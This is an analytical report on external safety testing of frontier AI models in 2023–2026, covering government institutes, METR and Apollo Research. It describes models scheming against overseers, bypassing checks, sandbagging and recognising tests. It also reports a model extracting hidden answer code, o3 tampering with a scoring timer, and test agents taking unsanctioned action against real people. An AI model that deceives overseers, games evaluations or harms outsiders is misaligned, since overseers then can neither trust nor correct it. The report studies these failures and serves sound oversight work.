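On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of approved partners. The Financial Times reported that the company had not given UK AISI access beforehand, although it had given access to comparable American organizations. It called this the first time a company had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Given the dispute of 2024, that must mean the first time since regular early access began. Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

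The British government avoided criticizing Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said UK AISI still worked closely with companies "including Anthropic", and pointed out that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release only the week before. This is a reasonable defense of the institute's relationships, but it doesn't answer the objection from Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, that an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth". He called for mandatory independent testing.

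Brundage called the decision a "worrying precedent" and thought UK AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI. If that is right, replacing a British test with an American one would lose some expertise even if CAISI had the same access. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected more such decisions. McBride argued that Washington increasingly sees its lead in AI as a security asset, so it may view a foreign institute that depends on early access to American models as an attempt to govern them from abroad.

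One withheld model is not enough to show that McBride is right, but the episode fits the wording agreed at Bletchley, which makes each government mainly responsible for models developed in its own country. Britain had set up its institute to rely on cooperation that the agreement encouraged but did not guarantee.

### Zero Energy

UK AISI's most striking result came on December 1, 2026, from a test of two OpenAI models on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practicing attacks and defense. The institute took five months to design, build and secure this range, called Zero Energy, working with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find, but the builders of Zero Energy planted none and followed many recommended security practices.

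| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. No human helped the models during the runs. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

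The test conditions favored the models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that OpenAI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error gave the models a head start. A real security team might have noticed the intrusion and stopped it. But an older model failed every time on the same network, so the newer models' success reflects a large advance in ability as well as easy conditions. Turning off the safeguards was the right choice for measuring that ability, since somebody may eventually steal a model or find a way around its refusals.

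UK AISI found that the results supported OpenAI's classification of both models as "Critical", OpenAI's term for a very high level of cyber capability. This is one of the clearest cases of an outside tester checking a developer's claim, because the claim was definite and the institute published results from its own test rather than relying on examples chosen by OpenAI. An audit would also have checked the more reassuring claim that the safeguards on the public version were good enough for a model with these abilities, which the Zero Energy test was not designed to do.

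UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13. OpenAI launched the model within about a week, and the institute published its results around two weeks after that. Four days was enough to show that the model could break into the network, but a failure in that time would have been weak evidence of safety, because a model that fails under a low limit on computing power may succeed under a higher one. The institute had published work earlier in 2026 showing that raising this limit changes a model's score.

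Scores can also overstate a model's ability. In July 2026 the institute found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a model may sometimes earn a point without having the skill the test was meant to measure. Testers have to read what the model did as well as count its successes.

### Which powers the institutes have

The 2020 report described four forms of auditing. One was an arrangement among government agencies, and another was an independent body with government-backed powers to punish. The institutes most resemble the arrangement among agencies. UK AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, CAISI draws evaluators from across the US government, and neither institute has powers to punish.

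| | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Test an unreleased model | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees |
| Test a public model | Yes | Yes |
| Compel a developer to hand over records | No | No |
| Publish results | Does so regularly | Had stopped publishing its research by November 2026 |
| Delay or block a release | No | No |

In June 2026, the US government issued the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directed officials to design a voluntary framework through which developers could let the government see the models most capable of hacking for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Because 30 days is a maximum, a company that offered two days would still be within the framework. The order also states that nothing in this part of it authorizes mandatory licensing or approval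 of new models.

CAISI had only a secondary role in this plan. The order assigned the design work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the agency responsible for civilian cyber defense, and told them to consult NIST, among others. The director of the NSA would use a classified test to decide which models were covered. The administration finalized the framework in August but had still not published it in September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. Outsiders therefore could not tell what standard a model had to meet.

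Even so, the US government can stop people from using a model. On June 12, ten days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. According to RUSI's essay, part of the justification was a disagreement over a possible jailbreak. Anthropic could not easily separate foreign users from American ones, so it cut off every customer three days after Fable 5 launched. The government lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 in July.

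This was a far harsher penalty than anything the institutes could impose, but Lutnick imposed it through export controls, and the government did not have to publish a test or standard that the model had failed. The auditing body imagined in 2020 would have tied its penalties to findings. The directive may also make voluntary testing harder, because CAISI belongs to the department that issued it. A company deciding whether to show CAISI a serious weakness now has to consider how the commerce secretary would respond.

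That is the best argument for keeping testers and enforcers apart. RUSI's essay makes a similar point about Europe, where companies hesitate to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator, with legal powers to request information and evaluate models. But if companies trust an institute because it has no power over them, they can also ignore it, as UK AISI discovered with Mythos 5.1. Legally requiring companies to provide models for testing would solve this without giving the testers any power over releases.

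Government testers also need somebody to check them. In July 2026, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a hacking test. AI agents with open internet access and some safety filters turned off had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). This was a serious failure by an organization whose job is to find such risks before they affect the public. But AISI published an account of the incident, then a technical investigation and a description of its new security measures, so outsiders can judge its response.

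CAISI has become harder to judge. That autumn the administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to a November 2026 Associated Press story, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). By then the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to another AP story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The center's independence from AI companies does little for the public if its findings go only to an administration with its own reasons to promote or punish those companies.

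## METR and Apollo Research test unreleased models (2023 to 2026)

METR and Apollo Research are outside both government and the AI companies, and they have published much more about unreleased models than CAISI has. METR measures how much a model can do without help, and Apollo tests whether it will deceive the people in charge of it. A company needs to know both before it lets a model work unsupervised.

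### How METR measures a time horizon

When METR's evaluation team was still part of ARC, it tested GPT-4 on the separate steps of copying itself. The test gave OpenAI some information about GPT-4 but no number to compare with the next model. METR's later method produces such a number, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) calls a 50% time horizon. It is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

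METR started with 170 tasks, nearly all in software and machine learning. A person takes three seconds to pick out which of four files is a shell script. Working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and writing a program to do it, takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, so that it runs 30 times faster, takes eight hours.

METR then timed professionals on most of the tasks and estimated times for the rest. The professionals had about five years' experience on average and made more than 800 attempts over 2,529 hours. For each task, METR took the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average.

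Next, METR connected each model to software tools and let it try every task about eight times. A program marked each attempt as a success or a failure. Where a task had a graded score, METR set the pass mark at roughly human performance. Finally, it fitted a curve to the results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person takes, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel out, so the chance of success is 50%.

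Suppose a model succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts at 15-minute tasks, 5 of 10 at one-hour tasks and 2 of 10 at four-hour tasks. With natural logarithms, the best fit is h = 60 minutes and β = 1, and the formula simplifies to h/(h + t). That gives 60/75 (80%) at 15 minutes, 60/120 (50%) at one hour and 60/300 (20%) at four hours. The model's time horizon is one hour, about the same as METR's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in *Measuring AI ability to complete long tasks*.

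The hour is the time a person would need for the task, and the model may finish much sooner. The model fails half of its one-hour tasks, so the number isn't a reason to trust it with jobs of that length. In the example, it reaches 80% reliability only on tasks of 15 minutes or less. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

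The time horizons grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling roughly every seven months. By January 2026, the figure was 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher.

Kwa and colleagues trust this trend more than any single model's horizon. If the tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the growth rate hardly changes. That makes the results more useful for forecasting than for a release decision, which depends on what one particular model can do. A horizon also depends on whose times are used to measure the tasks. On some repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Models also did worse on "messier" tasks, with less clear feedback, than on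 tidy ones of the same length.

### How Apollo tests for scheming

*Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke, 2025), a talk about Apollo's work, defines scheming as "covertly pursuing a misaligned goal" while hiding true abilities and objectives. Meinke says a model can scheme only if it can pursue a goal, understand its own situation, and work out that deception would serve the goal.

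Apollo's researchers give a model a job, some tools and often a goal. As the model works, it reads material showing that the people overseeing it want something different, which gives it a reason to deceive them. The researchers leave it an opportunity to do so and watch what it does. The instructions strongly emphasize the goal in some versions and don't emphasize it at all in others.

The researchers then read the model's actions alongside its written reasoning, which helps them tell deception from a mistake. They may also ask the model afterward what it did. Depending on the scenario, models have bypassed the checks on them or falsely described their work to their overseers.

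Apollo also tests for sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose to hide an ability. It gives the model an incentive to answer questions wrongly and looks for a drop in accuracy.

These tests are good at showing that a model can scheme but much worse at showing how often it would do so in ordinary use, because Apollo designs the scenarios to give the model a reason to deceive.

### GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-5

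OpenAI brought in METR and Apollo to test GPT-4o only after it had released the version that produces text, too late to affect that release. METR gave the model 86 multi-step tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general research, and found no significant improvement over GPT-4. In Apollo's 14 tasks, the model could answer questions about other people's beliefs quite well but was poor at using such knowledge when it had to act, so Apollo thought it unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. OpenAI published both results in August 2024 as an additional layer of validation.

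Apollo's results for o1 that December were more worrying. Apollo tested six frontier models, and TIME's *New tests reveal AI capacity for deception* reports that o1 was the only one to scheme at least once in every scenario. When researchers confronted o1 about what it had done, it confessed only about 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus.

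Apollo Research concluded that o1 was capable of basic scheming. *A Science of Scheming*, which lists Apollo's engagements, describes the version it tested simply as o1. Apollo published its study on the same day as OpenAI's system card, so users could read the warning at launch. OpenAI's decision to release o1 despite the finding was defensible, since Apollo had shown a basic ability in tests that strongly encouraged scheming and had not advised against the release.

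METR studied o1 in its time-horizon research, which mostly used released versions of models and was not part of any launch decision. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed attempts by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. GPT-4 repeated an action that wasn't working in 12 of its failures and o1 in two, but o1 abandoned the task too early in 16. The counts are not directly comparable because o1's failures were on harder tasks. Still, METR might have measured a longer horizon with better elicitation that kept o1 working.

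By August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, outside testing was a regular part of its launch preparations. OpenAI gave outside organizations early checkpoints of the model. METR also received extra information about the model and measured its time horizon. OpenAI says it reviewed METR's report for confidentiality and accuracy before publication. Apollo ran 26 evaluations on the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering, and found that the model deceived people in some scenarios and regularly reasoned about what the tests were for.

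OpenAI has said that outside assessments shaped its deployment decisions, but the most concrete change it describes was to a method. Assessors reviewed its plan for estimating the worst that someone could do with gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, and OpenAI altered the experiment in response. That change was useful, but much less significant than delaying a launch because outsiders objected.

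### Apollo's advice against Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo to look for anything its own testing had missed. Apollo tested an early snapshot of the model and found more strategic deception than in any frontier model it had studied before. The snapshot sometimes kept up the deception when questioned.

Apollo did not think the snapshot could cause catastrophic harm, and the snapshot was worse than two earlier Claude models at sabotaging other AI systems. But it deceived so often when deception was useful that Apollo wrote, "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally". Outside testers are seldom this direct. The British and American institutes, for example, had made no recommendation about releasing o1.

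In the model's system card, Anthropic published this advice and said its own staff had seen much the same behavior. It thought the main cause, though not the only one, was that the snapshot was far too willing to obey harmful system prompts. (A system prompt is the set of instructions that a business or developer gives a model at the start of a conversation.)

Anthropic had some reasonable objections to Apollo's tests. Apollo told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost" in most tests and never used a typical prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Artificial details, such as a company called SocialMedia Co., made it harder to know how the model would behave in real use. Even so, Anthropic called the increase over Claude Sonnet 3.7 "highly concerning".

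Anthropic then found that it had accidentally omitted the only dataset in this stage of training that contained harmful system prompts. It did not think this was the whole explanation and made several other changes to how it trained the model to behave. In one group of its own tests, Anthropic used system prompts to instruct the model to deceive users, for example by selling sham medical products through an advice app. Early snapshots almost always complied, while the final model complied about as rarely as previous Claude models.

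Anthropic did not have Apollo repeat its tests before the release. Anthropic ran similar tests itself and judged that the final model now behaved roughly like others already in use. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* thought it "a strange choice" not to bring Apollo back after such a serious warning.

The commenter was right. Apollo ran the comparison soon afterward and published it, with Anthropic's permission, four weeks after the release. In *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025), Apollo reported that the released model schemed significantly less than the early snapshot. Anthropic had been right about the direction of the change, but customers had only the company's word for it when they started using the model.

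Anthropic (2025) later added, in a report on sabotage risk, that Apollo had not shared the full details of its tests. This makes the improvement more convincing, because Anthropic could not simply have trained the model to pass them. It also means only Apollo could have repeated the tests exactly.

Anthropic followed Apollo's advice in a narrow sense, because the model it released was not the one Apollo had warned about. But Anthropic already knew about the problem and would probably have fixed it without Apollo's advice. Anthropic later reported that its alignment evaluations mainly influenced training at a general level, such as how much of the training should be about harmlessness, but it did not separate Apollo's influence from that of its own staff.

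The episode is good evidence that an outside tester can give a company unwelcome advice and that the company may publish it, but weak evidence that the advice made a difference. A clearer case would be one in which outside testers found a serious flaw that no one else had found, then checked the company's fix before launch.

### When a model recognizes the test

A model that detects that it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. If testers find no bad behavior, the model may be trustworthy, or it may only have adjusted its behavior for the test.

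In one Apollo experiment, removing a model's written thoughts about being tested raised its rate of scheming from 13% to 24%. Making the scenarios more realistic should help for a while, but a more capable model may also be better at spotting any remaining artificial details.

Models' awareness of being tested became a bigger problem soon after GPT-5. In September 2025, Apollo found strong awareness of testing and evidence of sandbagging in a snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In February 2026, it tested a checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 but declined to give a formal assessment. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique published on the forum LessWrong, says the model recognized tests too often for Apollo to get meaningful results.

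Apollo was right to decline, since a reassuring report based on tests the model had recognized would have been worse than no report. The critique argues that a leading evaluator's failure to reach a conclusion should have caused alarm and that Anthropic treated it as a minor detail. Anthropic released the model with its own assessment, which included an investigation of how well the model recognized tests. An accountant can also refuse to give an opinion on a company's books for lack of evidence, but lenders and regulators then want to know why. No comparable rule required Anthropic to delay the release until someone had a working test.

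In May 2026 Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark recognized tests at the highest rate Apollo had yet observed. Its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol two months later seemed better. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the model mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. Apollo also found no drop in accuracy when it gave the model a reason to answer wrongly.

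However, OpenAI acknowledged that the fall to 16% could mean either that Sol noticed tests less often or that it noticed them without writing that it had. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* called the second possibility "far scarier". Other results make it hard to believe that Sol was just less aware. OpenAI's monitoring found that Sol reasoned about how it would be graded slightly more often than GPT-5.5 did, and METR observed that Sol was substantially aware of its situation. These tests and their definitions differed from Apollo's, so the results don't contradict Apollo's figure, but they are a reason not to treat it as good news.

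Sol's guesses about what a test was measuring were often wrong, and in about 70% of samples from one of Apollo's sandbagging tests they were completely wrong. This is only slightly reassuring, because a model that acts on a wrong guess about a test still behaves differently than it would in real use.

Overall, Apollo found no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the older models it used for comparison. But those models were also good at recognizing tests, so this comparison provides less assurance than it once did. OpenAI published the results with the caveat about test awareness and released the model.

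### Three time horizons for one model

METR also tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, the model's full written reasoning, and a version without the usual safeguards. This was much better access than ARC had to GPT-4, whose final version ARC never saw. METR still could not estimate the model's time horizon reliably because the model cheated.

METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

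| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | – |

Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several long tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain. Its upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR (2026) did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of Sol's abilities.

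METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure is sensible for measuring useful work, because a model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task properly. But finding a forbidden shortcut is also an ability, and it matters when the worry is what a model could achieve against people's wishes. In that case, counting every cheat as a failure could make the model look less dangerous than it is.

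The amount of cheating also depends on the test. METR thought its prompts and task wording might have affected the rate. UK AISI, using its own hacking tasks, found that Sol tried to cheat in 12% of samples, slightly less than GPT-5.5's 15%. Sol may well have been unusually prone to cheating, but the rate on one set of tasks doesn't apply everywhere.

METR concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and that it fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. Because METR had no reliable time horizon for Sol, it based these judgments largely on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. OpenAI made the stronger claim that Sol was also below "High", the threshold beneath Critical.

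In the system card, OpenAI's summary of METR's work reports the cheating and METR's view that the result was not robust. The summary omits all three estimates but links to METR's full account. OpenAI suggested that the cheating might have come from better instruction-following and from training meant to make the model more persistent. It said that reducing such behavior in future models was a major focus of its research.

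Sol's cheating and its attempts to conceal misbehavior were fairly obvious, and OpenAI had caught other incidents internally and told METR about them. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behavior.

METR added that a future model with far fewer visible faults could worry it more, because the model might have learned to avoid detection, and someone who sees only its test behavior can't tell real improvement from better concealment. METR thought traditional testing before release could not settle this, because telling the two apart requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. Before it tested Sol, METR had piloted a broader kind of review, the Frontier Risk Report.

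### Close to auditing, but by invitation

| Request | What METR and Apollo's work added | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Extensive red-teaming | Repeated tests of autonomy and deception | Met for these two risks |
| Shared practices and tools | Published methods, some of which developers have used | Partly met |
| Community across companies | Two groups that tested several companies' models | Partly met |
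| Wider range of experts | Specialists in two fields, with little variety beyond them | Partly met |
| Auditors with privileged access | Unreleased versions and private information, but not free access to records | Partly met |
| Funding and accountability that keep auditors truthful | Developers chose the testers, and OpenAI could block reports | Not met |
| Public results | Reports by the testers, with summaries in system cards | Partly met |

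The biggest advance over the GPT-4 exercise and OpenAI's Network is that METR and Apollo can compare models from different companies. Apollo could tell Anthropic that its snapshot deceived people more than any other frontier model only because Apollo had also tested OpenAI's models. The 2020 report predicted this kind of benefit from a shared community of red-teamers. But two organizations are hardly a community, and confidentiality agreements limit what they can share.

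The 2020 report recommended that developers share their red-teaming practices, but here METR and Apollo Research did most of the sharing. For example, OpenAI used some of METR's machine-learning tasks in its own tests of GPT-4o, and the model failed all 10 attempts.

Much of this work also resembles auditing. METR judged Sol against a threshold in OpenAI's written safety framework, which is close to checking a claim against a stated standard. It had private information, including OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk. An auditor would need to check those answers against company records, but METR said it could not validate some of the most important points from outside.

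Like other outside testers, METR and Apollo needed an invitation to test an unreleased model. To its credit, Anthropic invited Apollo to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 after Apollo's unwelcome advice about Opus 4. But one company's good behavior is not the kind of accountability the 2020 report called for.

OpenAI's control over publication is a more definite weakness. Its legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post about Sol. METR understood informally that they would check only for confidential material, and it did not change its conclusions as a result of the review. However, the contract allowed OpenAI to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR considered the arrangement valuable for trying out methods, but told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

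## Disputes over access and time (2024 to 2026)

Limited access and limited time are separate problems, though critics often raise them together. An extra month of testing would not have let METR tell a safer model from one that hides its faults better, because that takes deeper access. The 2020 report's call for "privileged and secured access" gives some support to the complaint about access. People who object to a one-week test are applying their own standard, not one from the reports, though it may be a good one.

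### What each kind of access can rule out

Suppose a chemist spends a week trying to get instructions for a nerve agent out of a model, and fails. The model may lack the necessary information, have it but refuse to share it, be deliberately underperforming, or have a weakness the chemist didn't find. Each further kind of access helps rule out one of these explanations, though none does so with certainty.

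| Access | What the tester can do | What the tester can help rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Attack the product as a customer would | Familiar attacks work on the finished product |
| Early checkpoint | Attack a version before launch | Familiar attacks work on that version, while the developer can still fix it |
| Version without refusals | Ask harmful questions directly | The model knows the answer and is declining to give it |
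| Visible reasoning | Read the model's written thoughts | The model is openly planning to do badly |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further | A little training would bring out a hidden ability |
| Internals | Inspect the calculations inside the model | Some failures that typed prompts are unlikely to find |
| Company documents | Check training data, code and internal results | Something in the model's training made the test misleading |

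A company doesn't have to grant these in order. It could show its internal test results to somebody who has only the public product.

Testers who have only the public interface are in the weakest position, and their findings come only after the model's release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the product's safeguards can hide what the model is able to do, and that limits on requests may leave testers with too few results for sound statistics.

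In OpenAI's own biology tests of o3 in 2025, the launch candidates consistently refused to help with the operational steps of planning a biological threat, while a helpful-only version scored above 20% in every category of the same evaluation. A biologist who tested only the launch candidates would have seen that the refusals held but learned nothing about the knowledge behind them.

Testing a helpful-only version can also give misleading results. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that Apollo Research found the reasoning version of GPT-5 acting deceptively in about 4% of its test runs, and a helpful-only version in 28%. Removing the refusals evidently changed other behavior too, so although such a version is good for measuring what a model can do, it is a poor guide to how the released model will act.

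Fine-tuning matters because safety training may suppress an ability without removing it. Researchers have almost entirely undone the safety measures in some models by training them on a small number of harmful examples. If a developer claims that its model cannot help with a weapon, and somebody might steal or retrain that model, a tester needs to check the claim by fine-tuning the model in the same way.

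A tester with access to a model's internals can compute gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would affect the output, and use them to search automatically for a working attack instead of guessing. The inputs this search finds often look like gibberish that no human red-teamer would think to type.

### The case against black-box audits

Casper, Ezell and colleagues made the fullest argument for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They point out that people can type far more prompts than anyone could ever try, so without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee that a model is safe. Testers therefore have to guess which prompts matter, and their guesses bias the result. For example, they will probably miss a backdoor, which is a behavior someone has trained into a model to appear only after a particular trigger.

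Black-box testers also can't examine a model separately from the filters around it. A developer that knows the test questions in advance can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw. When testers do find a flaw, they can't see its cause, so the developer may only train the model on the failed examples and hope this fixes similar ones.

In one of the paper's examples, an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. With black-box access, the auditor can compare the answers it gives to many users. With access to internals, the auditor can train a simple program to predict the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the program fails, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics and so can't be adjusting its answers to them.

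That is better evidence than many similar-looking answers, but it isn't proof, since the program may have failed because it was too simple. Casper and colleagues accept that such methods are imperfect and that nobody had worked out how to analyze a large model thoroughly.

The argument that black-box access is not enough is right about audits but too strong if applied to all testing. In 2022, Anthropic's crowdworkers saw only the models' replies and still showed repeatedly that its early models had flaws. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a case for black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it gives direct evidence of how the system behaves in practice and carries fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with the argument for deeper access, which becomes necessary when a company wants to use a tester's failure to find anything as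 evidence that its model is safe.

Casper and colleagues also worried that a poor audit may be worse than none, because it gives the public unwarranted confidence. Early habits tend to stick, so they feared regulators might come to accept black-box testing as normal. Three of the authors worked at Apollo, which had an interest in better access, but the technical points don't depend on who made them.

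Practice has since improved, though less than it may seem. Charnock and colleagues classify access to a model's helpful-only version or written reasoning as black-box access, because the tester can't examine the model's internals.

### Keeping the secrets safe

Companies have good reasons to be careful about giving access. Anyone who obtained a model's weights could run it without safeguards. Partial access can leak secrets too. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which outsiders worked out details of a model's design from the probabilities it assigned to possible next words. Someone who studies a company's filters also learns how to get around them.

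Testers who work for several developers may also carry know-how from one to another. That was the appeal of the shared community proposed in the 2020 report, but it is a drawback for a company worried about its rivals.

UK AISI's accident during a hacking test in July 2026 is a stronger argument for caution than any hypothetical leak, because it shows that even a well-funded government tester can lose control of what it is testing.

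OpenAI says that by default it gives assessors models and information it plans to make public. It provides deeper access, such as helpful-only models, under strict security when an evaluation requires it. The policy is reasonable, but OpenAI decides what access an evaluation requires.

Casper and colleagues reply that auditors may be less likely to leak trade secrets than a developer's own staff, whom rivals regularly try to hire. This argument is convincing for know-how but less convincing for model weights, since every additional person with access adds some risk.

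They propose several ways to reduce that risk. A company could let auditors run their own procedures on a model through an interface that prevents them from copying it. Auditors could develop a test on a mock model, then send it to the company to run on the real one. For the most sensitive work, they could use a secure room at the company's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency already does something similar, sending more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities. Contracts and professional rules could also set penalties for leaks, as they do in accounting.

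Charnock and colleagues add ordinary precautions from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, logs of what each evaluator opened, and a staff member who handles the evaluators' requests. They are less optimistic about the newest technical tools. Secure enclaves, which can process data in a protected part of a computer without revealing it, still require everyone involved to be online at the same time. Companies also need staff to set all this up, who may be busy with a launch.

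The paper's main proposal is a common vocabulary of three access levels, which Charnock and colleagues relate to the EU code's requirement for "appropriate" access:

| Level | What evaluators get | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access and minimal information | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Some access to internals and substantial information | A significant jump in capability |
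| AL3 | Full access to internals and comprehensive information | A step change, or a release that depends on the result |

This would make system cards easier to compare, because "AL2 for 15 days" is far more informative than "early access". AEF-1, a 2025 standard for external evaluations, already calls for "sufficient technical access", but Charnock and colleagues note that neither it nor the EU code specifies when each method is necessary.

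The scheme is circular, however, because somebody has to judge how big a jump a model represents before the evaluators have seen it. A developer that underestimates its model would choose AL1, and the evaluators would struggle to correct the mistake.

### What METR learned from more access to GPT-5

METR's work on two OpenAI models, four months apart, shows the effect a modest increase in access can have. For o3, released in April 2025, OpenAI shared some of its internal test results and helped METR interpret the results of METR's own tests. METR found that the model cheated in about 1% of its attempts. In one task, to make code run faster, it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts, for example by changing the timer.

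A model that cheats might also hide its abilities. METR saw no sign of this in o3's outputs, but thought that outputs alone might not show it and that testers would probably need to see the model's reasoning.

For GPT-5 that August, OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning in some tests. METR used another AI model to check 789 runs and found no clear evidence of deliberate underperformance. But when its researchers read some of the reasoning themselves, they found a new reason for concern, because GPT-5 sometimes thought about being tested and changed its approach accordingly. It once correctly identified one of METR's own tasks.

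OpenAI also answered what METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) calls an "assurance checklist". It covered things that could have made the results misleading:

- Had OpenAI artificially suppressed any relevant ability?
- Had it trained the model in a way that put direct pressure on it to hide bad reasoning?
- Did it know of tools or techniques that would greatly improve the model's performance?

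OpenAI answered no to each. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 15 minutes, compared with 1 hour 30 minutes for o3. It concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, mislead them strategically about its abilities, or copy itself and escape control.

METR said the background information made it much more confident than it had been in earlier pre-release evaluations. It also had more time, three weeks compared with 15 days for o3, but six more days of reading o3's outputs would probably not have been enough to determine whether the model was deliberately underperforming.

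METR had to take OpenAI's answers on trust, as it later did with Sol. OpenAI could have given a false answer without being dishonest, since one team may not know what another has done to the model. METR also acknowledged that a sufficiently capable model could have undermined its tests, and that more dangerous models would need much stricter tests, perhaps with fine-tuning.

### From months to days

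In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had rushed to test GPT-4o. Three people familiar with the matter said the safety team was under pressure to finish a new set of tests for catastrophic risks in time for a May launch. The testers finished in a single week. OpenAI had invited employees to the launch party before the tests began. One of the three said "we basically failed at the process".

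A member of the team that ran the tests told the Post that a week had been enough, though the timing was "squeezed". The team had done practice runs beforehand and lined up human evaluators in several cities. If the results had been alarming, OpenAI would have launched an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held denied that the company had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future.

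The story is mostly about OpenAI's own testing program. GPT-4o's external red-teamers had been at work since early March, so outsiders had more than a week. But their months of work were no substitute for the week of tests meant to determine whether the model was too dangerous to release. The plan to use an earlier version was a sensible precaution, but it would have been a better one if the advisers who reviewed the results had not also been warned to expect little time.

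The following April, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time again. Chivers (2025), in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, summarized the change as a cut from months to days. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, who also described less thorough tests and fewer resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some evaluators had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. A current tester called this "reckless".

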